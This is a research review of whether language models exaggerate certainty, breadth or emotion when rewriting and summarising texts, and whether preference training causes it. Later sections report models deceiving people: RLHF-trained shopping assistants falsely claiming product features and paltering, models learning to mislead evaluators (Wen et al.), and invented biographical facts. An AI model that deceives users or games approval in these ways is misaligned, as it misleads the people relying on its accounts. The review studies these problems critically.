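If models inherit exaggeration from human writing rather than acquire it in preference training, a base model should exaggerate about as often as its preference-trained version when both rewrite the same texts. Existing comparisons suggest otherwise, but they tested question answering rather than rewriting. Belem and colleagues note that in these comparisons, a preference for words that strengthen certainty emerged only after RLHF.

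Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, even when asked only to paraphrase. Paraphrasing at full length involves neither a bolder genre nor any need to cut, so genre and shortening can't be the whole explanation. But models could still inherit the tendency from human writing in a broader way. The instruction for research findings told models to avoid copying phrases, so they often had to replace a hedge with something else. If most prose states things flatly, a model that drifts towards typical wording will strengthen hedged sentences more than it weakens firm ones.

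Models might instead strengthen the claims that their training text has led them to treat as true. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking the models about each claim separately. They found almost no relationship between a model's agreement with a claim and whether it made the claim sound more or less certain.

A model that learned to exaggerate only from human writing should exaggerate about as much as people do. If its rate is a weighted average of the rates in different genres, as described above, it can't exceed the highest of them. Yet by the same automatic measure, human news versions of the findings changed certainty in 23.9 per cent of cases, while every model's rate was above 44 per cent. The comparison is rough because the journalists had different instructions and knew more about the research. The human rate also depends heavily on the measure, since Wührl and colleagues' annotators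 found changes in 60 per cent of pairs from the same collection.

An inherited habit can also become stronger when a model generates text. If 60 per cent of writers would drop a hedge in some sentence, a model that always chooses the most probable wording will drop it every time. Belem and colleagues found that choosing words this way increased changes in certainty, mostly towards greater confidence. But their main results came from a setting that excludes only the least likely words, which should amplify a habit much less. A fairer test would give journalists, base models and preference-trained models the same sentences and instructions.

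## Whether current models inflate what they rewrite

Most of the finished models tested make a text's claims more certain and broader more often than they tone them down, though some clearly don't. Results for emotional language conflict, partly because researchers have measured it in very different ways.

### How certain a rewrite sounds

Belem and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether rewriting changes how certain a text sounds. They gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased every sentence, rewrote each finding in the style of The New York Times, and simplified each X-ray sentence for a patient. The researchers picked half the X-ray sentences because they sounded uncertain, so the sample contains many more hedges than ordinary reports do.

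To score the rewrites, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each one with its source. They labeled the two texts A and B, without identifying the original, and asked which expressed the main finding with more certainty. The model could answer "clearly" or "slightly" for either text, or "no clear difference". They ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and counted a tie when the two answers favored different texts.

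They then checked this automatic judge against 129 people, who rated 240 of the pairs. The raters often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical rater. The judge is therefore at least as good as one person, but one person isn't very reliable at this task. In one pair, both texts state that the scan can't settle whether there is fluid around the heart, yet the judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain.

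Errors like that one increase the number of apparent changes. But if they go in either direction equally often, they add equally to the counts of raised and lowered certainty, and the difference between the two stays the same. The difference is therefore more reliable than the total, and it is also the measure of whether a model is biased.

Certainty changed in 38 to 64 per cent of the paraphrased findings and 44 to 75 per cent of the news versions, depending on the model. The rates for X-ray sentences were lower, at 24 to 38 per cent for paraphrases and 13 to 27 per cent for simplified versions.

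Most of these changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only changes that the judge called clear, the rate for news versions fell to between 4 and 16 per cent. The 75 per cent figure, which also appears in the paper's abstract, therefore measures how often a close reader could detect any shift, not how often a rewrite would mislead someone.

Three of the five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-8B) raised certainty between 1.5 and 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both research findings and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano was about even on findings but raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on X-ray sentences. Llama 3.3 70B was even on findings and lowered certainty more often on X-ray sentences. When only clear changes counted, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

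A lean towards greater certainty could come partly from the sources, since a heavily hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it. To test this, the researchers ranked the findings by certainty and compared the top and bottom quarters. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain findings and lowered it in 20 to 50 per cent of the most certain ones. These models therefore moved both groups towards the middle, but they moved the hedged findings more often.

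Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite also raised the certainty of about a fifth of the findings that were already the most certain. In one of these, Gemini changed "sound evidence" of a relationship between early-life harms and violent aggression to "a clear link", and a call for more efficient prevention to an "urgent need" for prevention.

Belem and colleagues don't separate overstatement from understatement in the 23.9 per cent rate for journalists' own versions. The rate suggests that journalists alter certainty less often than models do, but it can't show whether they also lean less towards overstatement. Shortening explains only part of the models' lean, and the models' beliefs about the claims explain almost none of it.

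### Differences between developers

Belem and colleagues repeated the two tasks with the most changes on larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The "lowered" columns here are the total rate of change minus the rate of increase.

| Model | News version: raised | News version: lowered | X-ray paraphrase: raised | X-ray paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
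| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

When rewriting science as news, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it two and a half times as often as it lowered it. With 397 findings, a gap of less than about seven percentage points between the two rates could be due to chance. The gaps for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are far larger. Like Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty more often than it lowered it, but its gap is only just above that threshold.

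In one rewrite, GPT-5.4 nano lowered the strength of a claim by adding a second hedge. The original finding ended by suggesting "the value of" a way to test cancer drugs on tumours grown in chicken eggs. The rewrite suggested that the method "may provide a valuable platform".

The same models behaved differently on X-rays. GPT-5.4 raised certainty almost six times as often as it lowered it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model in the table that lowered certainty more often than it raised it. We therefore can't call GPT-5.4 a cautious rewriter in general, or expect a model's record on one kind of text to predict its record on another. Larger models didn't reliably do better either. The bias towards certainty shrank with model size in Claude's rewrites of news, but not in Gemini's.

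Because the judge was a GPT model, it might have rated other GPT models' rewrites differently. Belem and colleagues checked part of the results with an older classifier trained by Wührl and colleagues, which has no connection to OpenAI. The classifier's results also showed GPT-5.4 mini lowering certainty in news versions more often (16.4 per cent) than raising it (10.8 per cent). But its results for Llama contradicted the judge's. They showed Llama raising certainty in 11.8 per cent of X-ray paraphrases and lowering it in 1.2 per cent, so Llama's apparent caution may be an artifact of the judge.

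### Longer texts and repeated rewriting

People usually ask models to rewrite more than one sentence at a time, so a further test used longer texts. The models paraphrased or summarised 500 whole abstracts, and paraphrased or simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge first matched each claim in the rewrite to its counterpart in the original, then compared their certainty.

Certainty changed less often in the abstracts, in 15 to 25 per cent of matched claims, but a much larger share of the changes raised it. Even GPT-5.4 nano, which had raised and lowered certainty about equally often with single findings, raised it about three times as often as it lowered it. For Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite the ratio was about 11 to 1. In the X-ray reports, certainty changed in only 2 to 5 per cent of sentences. Belem and colleagues didn't check this version of the judge against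 human ratings, so the ratios are much less reliable than those for single sentences. If they are roughly right, the single-sentence tests understate the bias in ordinary use.

Changes can also build up when a model rewrites its own output. The researchers had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for up to five rounds. Nearly all the change to research findings came in the first round, but the change to X-ray sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku had raised certainty in 20 per cent of the X-ray sentences after one round and in 40 per cent after five, while lowered certainty hardly became more common. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became effusions that "may be present" and finally "are present".

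X-ray sentences may be more vulnerable because they contain about three times as many hedges per hundred words, so each round of rewriting still has hedges to weaken. Few people would ask a model to rewrite the same paragraph five times, but a text can easily pass through several models when one person summarises a report with an assistant and another asks for a summary of that summary.

### How widely a finding applies

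A summary can keep every "may" in its source and still extend a result about one group of patients to everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models summarized 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles.

A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

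Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion and 80 a narrow one. A model therefore had four times as many chances to broaden a conclusion as to narrow one, and the raw counts exaggerate its bias. Dividing each count by the number of chances gives a fairer comparison. These are the newer models' results when the instruction was simply to summarise:

| Model | Narrow conclusions broadened | Broad conclusions narrowed |
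|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Llama and ChatGPT-4o are clearly biased toward broadening conclusions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has almost no bias, since it broadened narrow conclusions at about the same rate as it narrowed broad ones. The figures in the right-hand column are rough because they are based on only 20 broad conclusions.

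Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models mostly did worse. Among OpenAI's models, the share of medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 34 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 65 per cent for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 per cent for ChatGPT-4.5. Among Meta's models, the share rose from 51 per cent for Llama 2 to 89 per cent for Llama 3.3.

They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But 40 per cent of summaries from the last Claude version tested had a broad conclusion, only one point below ChatGPT-4.5, which did differ significantly. Claude's share also rose with each version, from 19 to 31 to 40 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had a broad conclusion twice as often as the original abstracts did.

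The study's best-known figure, an odds ratio of 4.85, comes from comparing models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had already written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly broader than the articles, and the experts' were not. The ratio compares odds rather than percentages, so if half the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, 83 per cent of the models' would.

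The ratio also combines results from very different models. The paper's regression results imply a ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's developer interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison didn't include Claude.

A bigger difficulty is that much of the effect is a change in verb tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes by type for the older models, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that became broader equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. The definitions probably explain the match, since statements about whole categories had to be in the present tense to count.

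Some of these shifts are serious. ChatGPT-4o turned a finding that healthy habits were "associated with" a lower risk of diabetes into a claim that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Others are trivial, such as a summary in which coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats where the abstract had "did not". Medical journals also often prefer the past tense for results, which may partly explain why the experts generalized less. The study is good evidence that models in early 2025 described results in more general terms than their sources did, but it probably overstates how often readers would be misled about whom the results apply to.

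Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's share of broad conclusions on the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, falling from 31 to 24 per cent. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. A broad conclusion isn't obviously an "inaccuracy", so the instruction may not have covered what they were measuring.

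Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, also mattered. At a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased changes in certainty, mostly towards greater certainty. The two studies used different models and measured different traits, so both results could be right, but together they don't support a general rule that less randomness makes a rewrite more faithful.

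### Newer models that write research reports

In the more recent *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied a different task, in which systems search for documents and combine them into a long report with citations. They define smoothing as drawing a stronger or broader conclusion than the cited documents justify. For example, one system judged a method of generating images to be more promising than its main rival. In one of the papers it cited, the method beat a rival system in human ratings but scored lower on an automatic benchmark.

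For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat scores of 3 and above as materially misleading. On the largest of their four sets of questions, these are the shares of conclusions that reached that level:

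| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

The developers rank in the same order as in Belem and colleagues' news versions, with OpenAI's models overstating least and Google's most. Two studies with different tasks, judges and model versions are unlikely to agree on this order by chance, although with three developers the probability is one in six.

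But the scale measures only overstatement. A report that was far too cautious would score 1, so the study shows how often these systems overstate, but not whether they overstate more often than they understate. A search specifically for contrary evidence will find some against most conclusions, including many that a careful human reviewer would write, and Singha Roy and colleagues had no human reports for comparison. The systems also differ in more than their models. Gemini Deep Research cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT models and wrote the longest reports.

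Some of the overstatement comes from citing unopened pages rather than from rewriting. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited, so it couldn't preserve the hedges in the rest.

### Charged language

Scores for certainty and breadth miss additions that only make a text more exciting. Belem and colleagues print a few randomly chosen news versions, some of which contain such additions. Qwen3-8B, given the finding that growth factors could help amputation wounds regenerate, added that this was "offering new hope for advanced healing therapies". *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) gives an example from a scientific text, where the rewrite added that a result was "shedding new light on the complex history of human migration". Its list of changes also includes the loss of numbers, method names and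 everyday illustrations, which would make a text duller.

Different models can strengthen or weaken the same claim. Another of the randomly chosen findings reported the "remarkable efficacy" of a drug-delivery system for ovarian cancer. In its news version, Llama wrote that researchers had "made a breakthrough", while Claude Haiku wrote only that the system showed "promise", which is weaker than the original. These are single examples from a task that asked for newspaper style, so they can't show how common either change is.

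*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares the number of emotional words in students' and language models' edits of 86 student essays on self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after receiving expert feedback. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model edited the same first drafts.

In general revisions, the models used 37 to 54 per cent more positive words and 24 to 38 per cent more negative ones, while the students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5 per cent. The largest of these increases is only about half the size of the rough doubling described in the paper's introduction. Adjectives rose by 57 to 90 per cent in general revisions, and by 40 to 87 per cent even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

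As with the stories that van Nuenen studied, part of this rise occurs because the models also cut pronouns by about half and words such as "the" by a quarter to a half, so the remaining words make up a larger share of the text. If such words fell from 20 to 10 per cent of a text, that alone would raise the share of emotional words by about 12 per cent. This effect doesn't explain most of the increase in positive words. But the count doesn't separate dramatic adjectives from relevant nouns, and the models were revising arguments, which the writers may have wanted to be stronger.

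That defence is weaker for a grammar edit. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, embellished the claim by removing "perhaps", which made the conclusion firmer. It also introduced an error by reversing the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which contradicts the conclusion.

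The paper's finding that model use makes writing more neutral comes from a separate experiment, in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini were 68.9 per cent more likely to take no side than essays by people without a model. This doesn't conflict with the rise in emotional words, because an essay can take no side and still use emotional language. The heavy users were also having the model write an essay for them rather than rewrite a finished one.

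### Framing and sentiment in summaries

Summaries can also slant a story through emphasis. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often one-sentence summaries of BBC articles present the news through a particular interpretation, for example by blaming someone or using evaluative words. The human summary of one article reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's summary described "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals", which is more dramatic but too vague to distinguish these products from any other meat.

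Three GPT models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries was framed. As a check, experts labelled 320 of the summaries. They found framing in 77.8 per cent of those the models had called framed and in 16.3 per cent of the rest. The researchers used these results to adjust the framing rates.

The larger models among the 27 tested, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, often framed the news more than the human summarisers did. Nearly all of them exceeded the human rate of about 53 per cent on politics, and many exceeded the human rate of 31 per cent on health and science. Small, older models were often below the human rate, but Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that these models' summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

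Models further trained on the human summaries framed less than their counterparts without that training, by between 8 and 19 percentage points. This was imitation training, not preference training, and a model taught to copy fairly plain summaries would be expected to write plainer ones. Still, the comparison shows that a model's size and original training don't fix how much it frames.

The study is incomplete evidence of embellishment because it compares a model's summary with a human summary, not with the article. If the article described a growing scandal, the model's version would count as framed even though it was faithful. Leaving out a fact can also count as framing, even when it makes the summary less dramatic.

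*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries with their sources. GPT-4o mini labelled 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and then labelled four models' summaries of them in the same way. Averaged across the models and both kinds of text, the summary's label differed from the original's in about 22 per cent of cases.

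We can group those changes by whether they moved away from neutral or towards it. Each range covers the four models:

| Source | Neutral source, charged summary | Charged source, neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| News interviews | 10–12% | 11–16% |
| Product reviews | 2–3% | 10–28% |

The interviews show little bias either way. In the reviews, models removed sentiment much more often than they added it, which fits the flattening that Krasitskii and colleagues found in summaries of emotional texts. But the percentages are shares of all the texts, and most product reviews probably aren't neutral, so the models had more chances to remove sentiment than to add it. The models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small open ones, are also old. Alessa and colleagues' results are best read as a warning that models can change a text's tone without making it more dramatic.

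### Opinions the source never expressed

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. One fault they looked for was editorialisation, in which an assistant adds words that imply an opinion or value judgement and aren't in the source it cites.

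They found significant editorialisation in 141 of the 2,221 answers that drew on the broadcasters' own content, or 6 per cent. Gemini's rate was 11 per cent, which implies about 5 per cent for the other three combined. In one answer, ChatGPT described the method behind President Trump's tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. In another, Perplexity called the method a "politically motivated formula", a description that appeared in neither of the German reports it cited.

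These additions embellish, but the category also includes opinions that make a story milder. Reviewers at a Dutch broadcaster objected when ChatGPT described "positive developments" in the fight against climate change, because readers might take this as the broadcaster's view.

Other errors in the study clearly understate the source material. ChatGPT wrote, in a response to a Belgian broadcaster, that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, scientists had investigated only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Omitting the 29 cut the apparent share from 86 per cent to 11 per cent. Perplexity changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in a direct quotation from a union leader. The new wording is still strong, but less so.

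The assistants were using several sources to answer questions rather than rewriting one text, and the EBU study has no comparable figure for human journalists. It also dates from May and June 2025, and assistants may have improved since. The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier, and found that the share of its answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 per cent in that test to 37 per cent in the EBU study.

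The seven studies differ in what they measured and in the text they used for comparison, so their percentages can't be averaged into a single rate of embellishment:

| Study | Trait measured | Direction | Comparison text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | Expressed certainty | Up in most models; down for GPT-5.4 on science news | Source sentence or document |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Breadth of conclusions | Broader in most models; nearly even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Abstract or article, and expert summaries |
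| Singha Roy and colleagues | Conclusions stronger or broader than the evidence | Frequent overstatement; understatement not scored | Documents cited in the report |
| *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* | Emotional words | Up, both positive and negative | First drafts, and students' own revisions |
| Pastorino and Moosavi | Presence of framing | Often above the human rate in larger models | Human summaries of the same articles |
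| Alessa and colleagues | Positive, negative or neutral sentiment | Little bias for interviews; towards neutral for reviews | Source text |
| EBU | Added opinion or value judgement | Added in 6% of answers; direction not scored | News content cited in the answer |

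## Whether the preference step is the cause

When a chatbot embellishes more often than human writers do, any stage of its training could be responsible. If $e$ is the share of rewrites that embellish, the chatbot's excess over people is the sum of the changes along the way:

$$e_{\text{preference}}-e_{\text{human}}=(e_{\text{base}}-e_{\text{human}})+(e_{\text{examples}}-e_{\text{base}})+(e_{\text{preference}}-e_{\text{examples}})$$

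Suppose, with made-up figures, that people embellish 20 per cent of their rewrites and a base model embellishes 24 per cent. The model's rate rises to 35 per cent after training on example answers, then falls to 31 per cent after preference training. Someone who compared only the final model with people would find that it embellishes more often, by 11 percentage points, and might blame preference training, even though that step reduced the rate by 4 points.

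The most important comparison is therefore between the example-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model. The base model helps show how much of a habit was there from the start, but it is hard to test fairly because it doesn't reliably follow a request to paraphrase and may copy the style of any sample paraphrases used to explain the task. The example answers used in tuning can also have a large effect. Pastorino and Moosavi's models, for instance, framed the news less after training on human summaries.

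Recent base models may also have learned from text that earlier assistants wrote, so a habit picked up from those assistants could be mistaken for one learned from human writing. Partly for this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) includes OpenAI's old davinci-002.

### Confident phrasing

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of how models express certainty at all three stages. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, they tested three OpenAI models that they describe as a base model, an example-tuned model and an RLHF model. They asked multiple-choice questions, usually with a request to express certainty or explain the reasoning, and counted strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

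OpenAI's base and example-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while its RLHF model used more strengtheners. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal between their base and chat versions, though those comparisons combine the effects of example tuning and RLHF. This is fairly good evidence that the preference step made answers sound more confident, but OpenAI's three models may have differed in other ways.

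The preference data give only a partial explanation. Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets behind an open reward model, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. Weakeners appeared in 4.47 per cent of chosen texts and 5.02 per cent of rejected ones, so raters slightly disfavoured them. But strengtheners appeared in 2.72 per cent of chosen texts and 2.95 per cent of rejected ones, so raters didn't favour them either.

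The reward model penalised doubt much more heavily. For answers to questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengthened ones and −1.86 for weakened ones. A model trained on these scores would therefore learn to state things plainly when it could. But if the prompt required it to say how certain it was, it would have to use either a strengthener or a weakener. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 2.68-point gap between them means that the strengthener would be preferred 94 per cent of the time. That could explain why RLHF models used strengtheners that raters didn't especially like.

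If the same preferences apply to paraphrasing, we should expect a model to drop "may" more often than it adds "certainly". The chest X-ray example from Belem and colleagues shows this kind of certainty inflation. Newer work has strengthened the evidence for both the preference and the inflation. Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models still penalise hedged answers, and Belem and colleagues found that most of the current models they tested raise the certainty of their sources more often than they lower it. But neither study compares a model before and after preference training, and the reward-model tests concern the assistant's own doubt rather than doubt expressed in a source.

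### Longer answers and false details

Research on factual accuracy has already suggested that preference training encourages invented detail. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 models in the usual stages and checked biographies the models wrote from memory. They found that the standard reward often favoured longer, more detailed answers, and that training on it led to more false claims. The reward came from the example-tuned model scoring its own answers, not directly from people, and the researchers used those scores to choose pairs for DPO.

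A smaller experiment in the paper shows how much the results depend on the preference pairs. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to write biographies, and counted the correct and incorrect claims in each biography.

| Source of the preferred biographies | Correct facts before → after DPO | False facts before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own output, chosen for accuracy | 13.4 → 15.4 | 21.8 → 20.7 |
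| A version of the model with access to documents | 13.5 → 12.7 | 23.7 → 34.9 |

The biographies written using documents were more accurate than the model's own, yet training the model to prefer them increased the number of false facts it wrote by nearly half. Lin and colleagues suggest that these biographies contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to make claims that its knowledge couldn't support.

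This explanation applies less to a paraphrase, because the facts are already in the prompt. A general habit of adding detail might still carry over, and once the model had used everything in the source, any further detail would have to come from outside it. The study didn't test this.

DPO can improve summaries when the preferred texts are more faithful to a supplied source. *TrueBrief* (2026) describes pairing good summaries with corrupted versions, made either by replacing names and other details with false ones or by adding baseless information. Training on these pairs made the summaries of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters markedly more faithful, but the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was smaller in larger models. Preference training therefore has no fixed effect on faithfulness. To explain embellishment in a particular assistant, we would need to know what its developer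 rewarded.

### What Machine Bullshit measured

*Machine Bullshit* seems to support the approval view more strongly than any other before-and-after study. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The researchers compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b with versions trained with RLHF to maximise users' immediate satisfaction, and used another language model to check the answers for four faults.

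| Fault | Definition | Rise in Marketplace | Rise in BullshitEval | Rise on political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Flowery language without substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | Literally true statements that mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

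Marketplace is a set of 1,200 shopping conversations in which the assistant has a list of product features but the customer sees only prices. BullshitEval covers 2,400 situations involving 100 assistant roles, such as car salesperson or financial adviser.

The paper's text doesn't specify whether the rises are relative or in percentage points. Percentage points seem more likely, at least for Marketplace, because a related test in the same setting found changes of that size. When the product list didn't specify whether an item had the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed it did in 20.9 per cent of cases before RLHF and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When the list showed that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. A relative rise of 55.6 per cent in unverified claims would be surprisingly small by comparison.

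In one example, a list of three microwaves didn't specify whether one of them had a quick-start button. The original model's reply to the customer included this caveat, but the RLHF version's reply listed the button for all three. This is very close to an unfaithful rewrite, because the prompt contained the correct information and the model changed it.

But the customer wanted help choosing a microwave, not a restatement of the product list. The trained model had learned to satisfy customers who could see only the prices, so a false claim could please them. Someone who asks for a paraphrase, however, has usually supplied the source and can check the result against it, although many people won't. The models in *Machine Bullshit* also came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, and the paper doesn't describe how that project produced its satisfaction ratings.

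The starting models had probably already had some preference training, since their answers in the examples read like those of ordinary chat assistants. If so, the study shows the effect of adding training for immediate satisfaction, rather than the effect of an ordinary preference step. The increases were also much smaller outside the shopping task.

The four faults overlap only partly with embellishment. Empty rhetoric is the closest, as in a description of a car that "combines style, charm, and adventure". Paltering often works by leaving things out, which can make a text more favourable without making it more vivid. Weasel words include "may" and "some", so a faithful paraphrase of the Leeds study could count against a model more than one that dropped the "may". If anything, an increase in weasel words suggests less certainty inflation.

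On 30 test answers, the automatic judge also agreed with the majority of ten people less often about empty rhetoric (70 per cent) than about unverified claims (90 per cent). The finding about false product claims is therefore stronger evidence than the finding about flowery language, although flowery language is more relevant to embellishment.

### A result that depended on hidden text

Supporters of the approval view also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., ICLR 2025). Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They reported that RLHF made the models better at persuading human evaluators that their answers were right, but no more accurate, and described this as a side effect of standard training.

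Other researchers later examined the code and found major problems. In the reading task, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, or roughly 360 words, before passing it to the model. The remaining text didn't contain the answers to most questions. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded convincing. After training, the models gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98 per cent of their answers.

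The reviewers repeated one version of the reading experiment with the full story available to both models. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy now rose during training along with the reward, the opposite of the original result.

The missing text may not explain the whole difference. When the reviewers removed it again and kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell during training. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, the version of the reading task with a specially trained reward model, or the training for the programming task. Their failure to reproduce one result therefore doesn't disprove the others.

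Wen and colleagues replied that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They still regard the experiment as an example of unintended deception. Such conditions are reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't disclose them, and many readers took it as evidence about ordinary RLHF.

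The dispute suggests that, for rewriting, it matters whether the rater or reward model can see the source. El and Zou's simulated readers could not see it, but raters and reward models in standard summary training, such as OpenAI's early project, can. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that preference training makes paraphrases less faithful when the judge can check them against the source.

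### Favourite words and punctuation

Researchers have also compared models before and after tuning to find the source of their characteristic style. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B and asked them to continue. The Instruct version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base model, "underscore" 29 times as often and "revolutionize" nearly 13 times as often. Of these words, only "revolutionize" would usually exaggerate a finding.

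The researchers then tested whether people like the overused words. They had Llama write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, then picked the 30 abstracts whose versions differed most in their use of these words. For each abstract, people recruited mostly in Africa chose between a version with many of the words and one of similar length with few. They chose the version with more of the words in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 ratings, a small preference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

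The participants' 52.4 per cent preference is too small to explain the largest increases on its own. It corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, the reweighting formula would multiply the odds of a favoured text by about 2.6, far less than the 84-fold increase in "nuanced". When the wordier version of an abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6 per cent of the time.

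A reward model might have exaggerated the raters' preference, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest happened with jargon. Meta's raters may also have had different tastes from the participants. The Instruct model had also been through example tuning and safety training, which Juzek and Ward consider unlikely causes but didn't test separately. The experiment supports the idea that a slight preference can contribute to a habit of wording, but it doesn't show that the preference step alone produced it.

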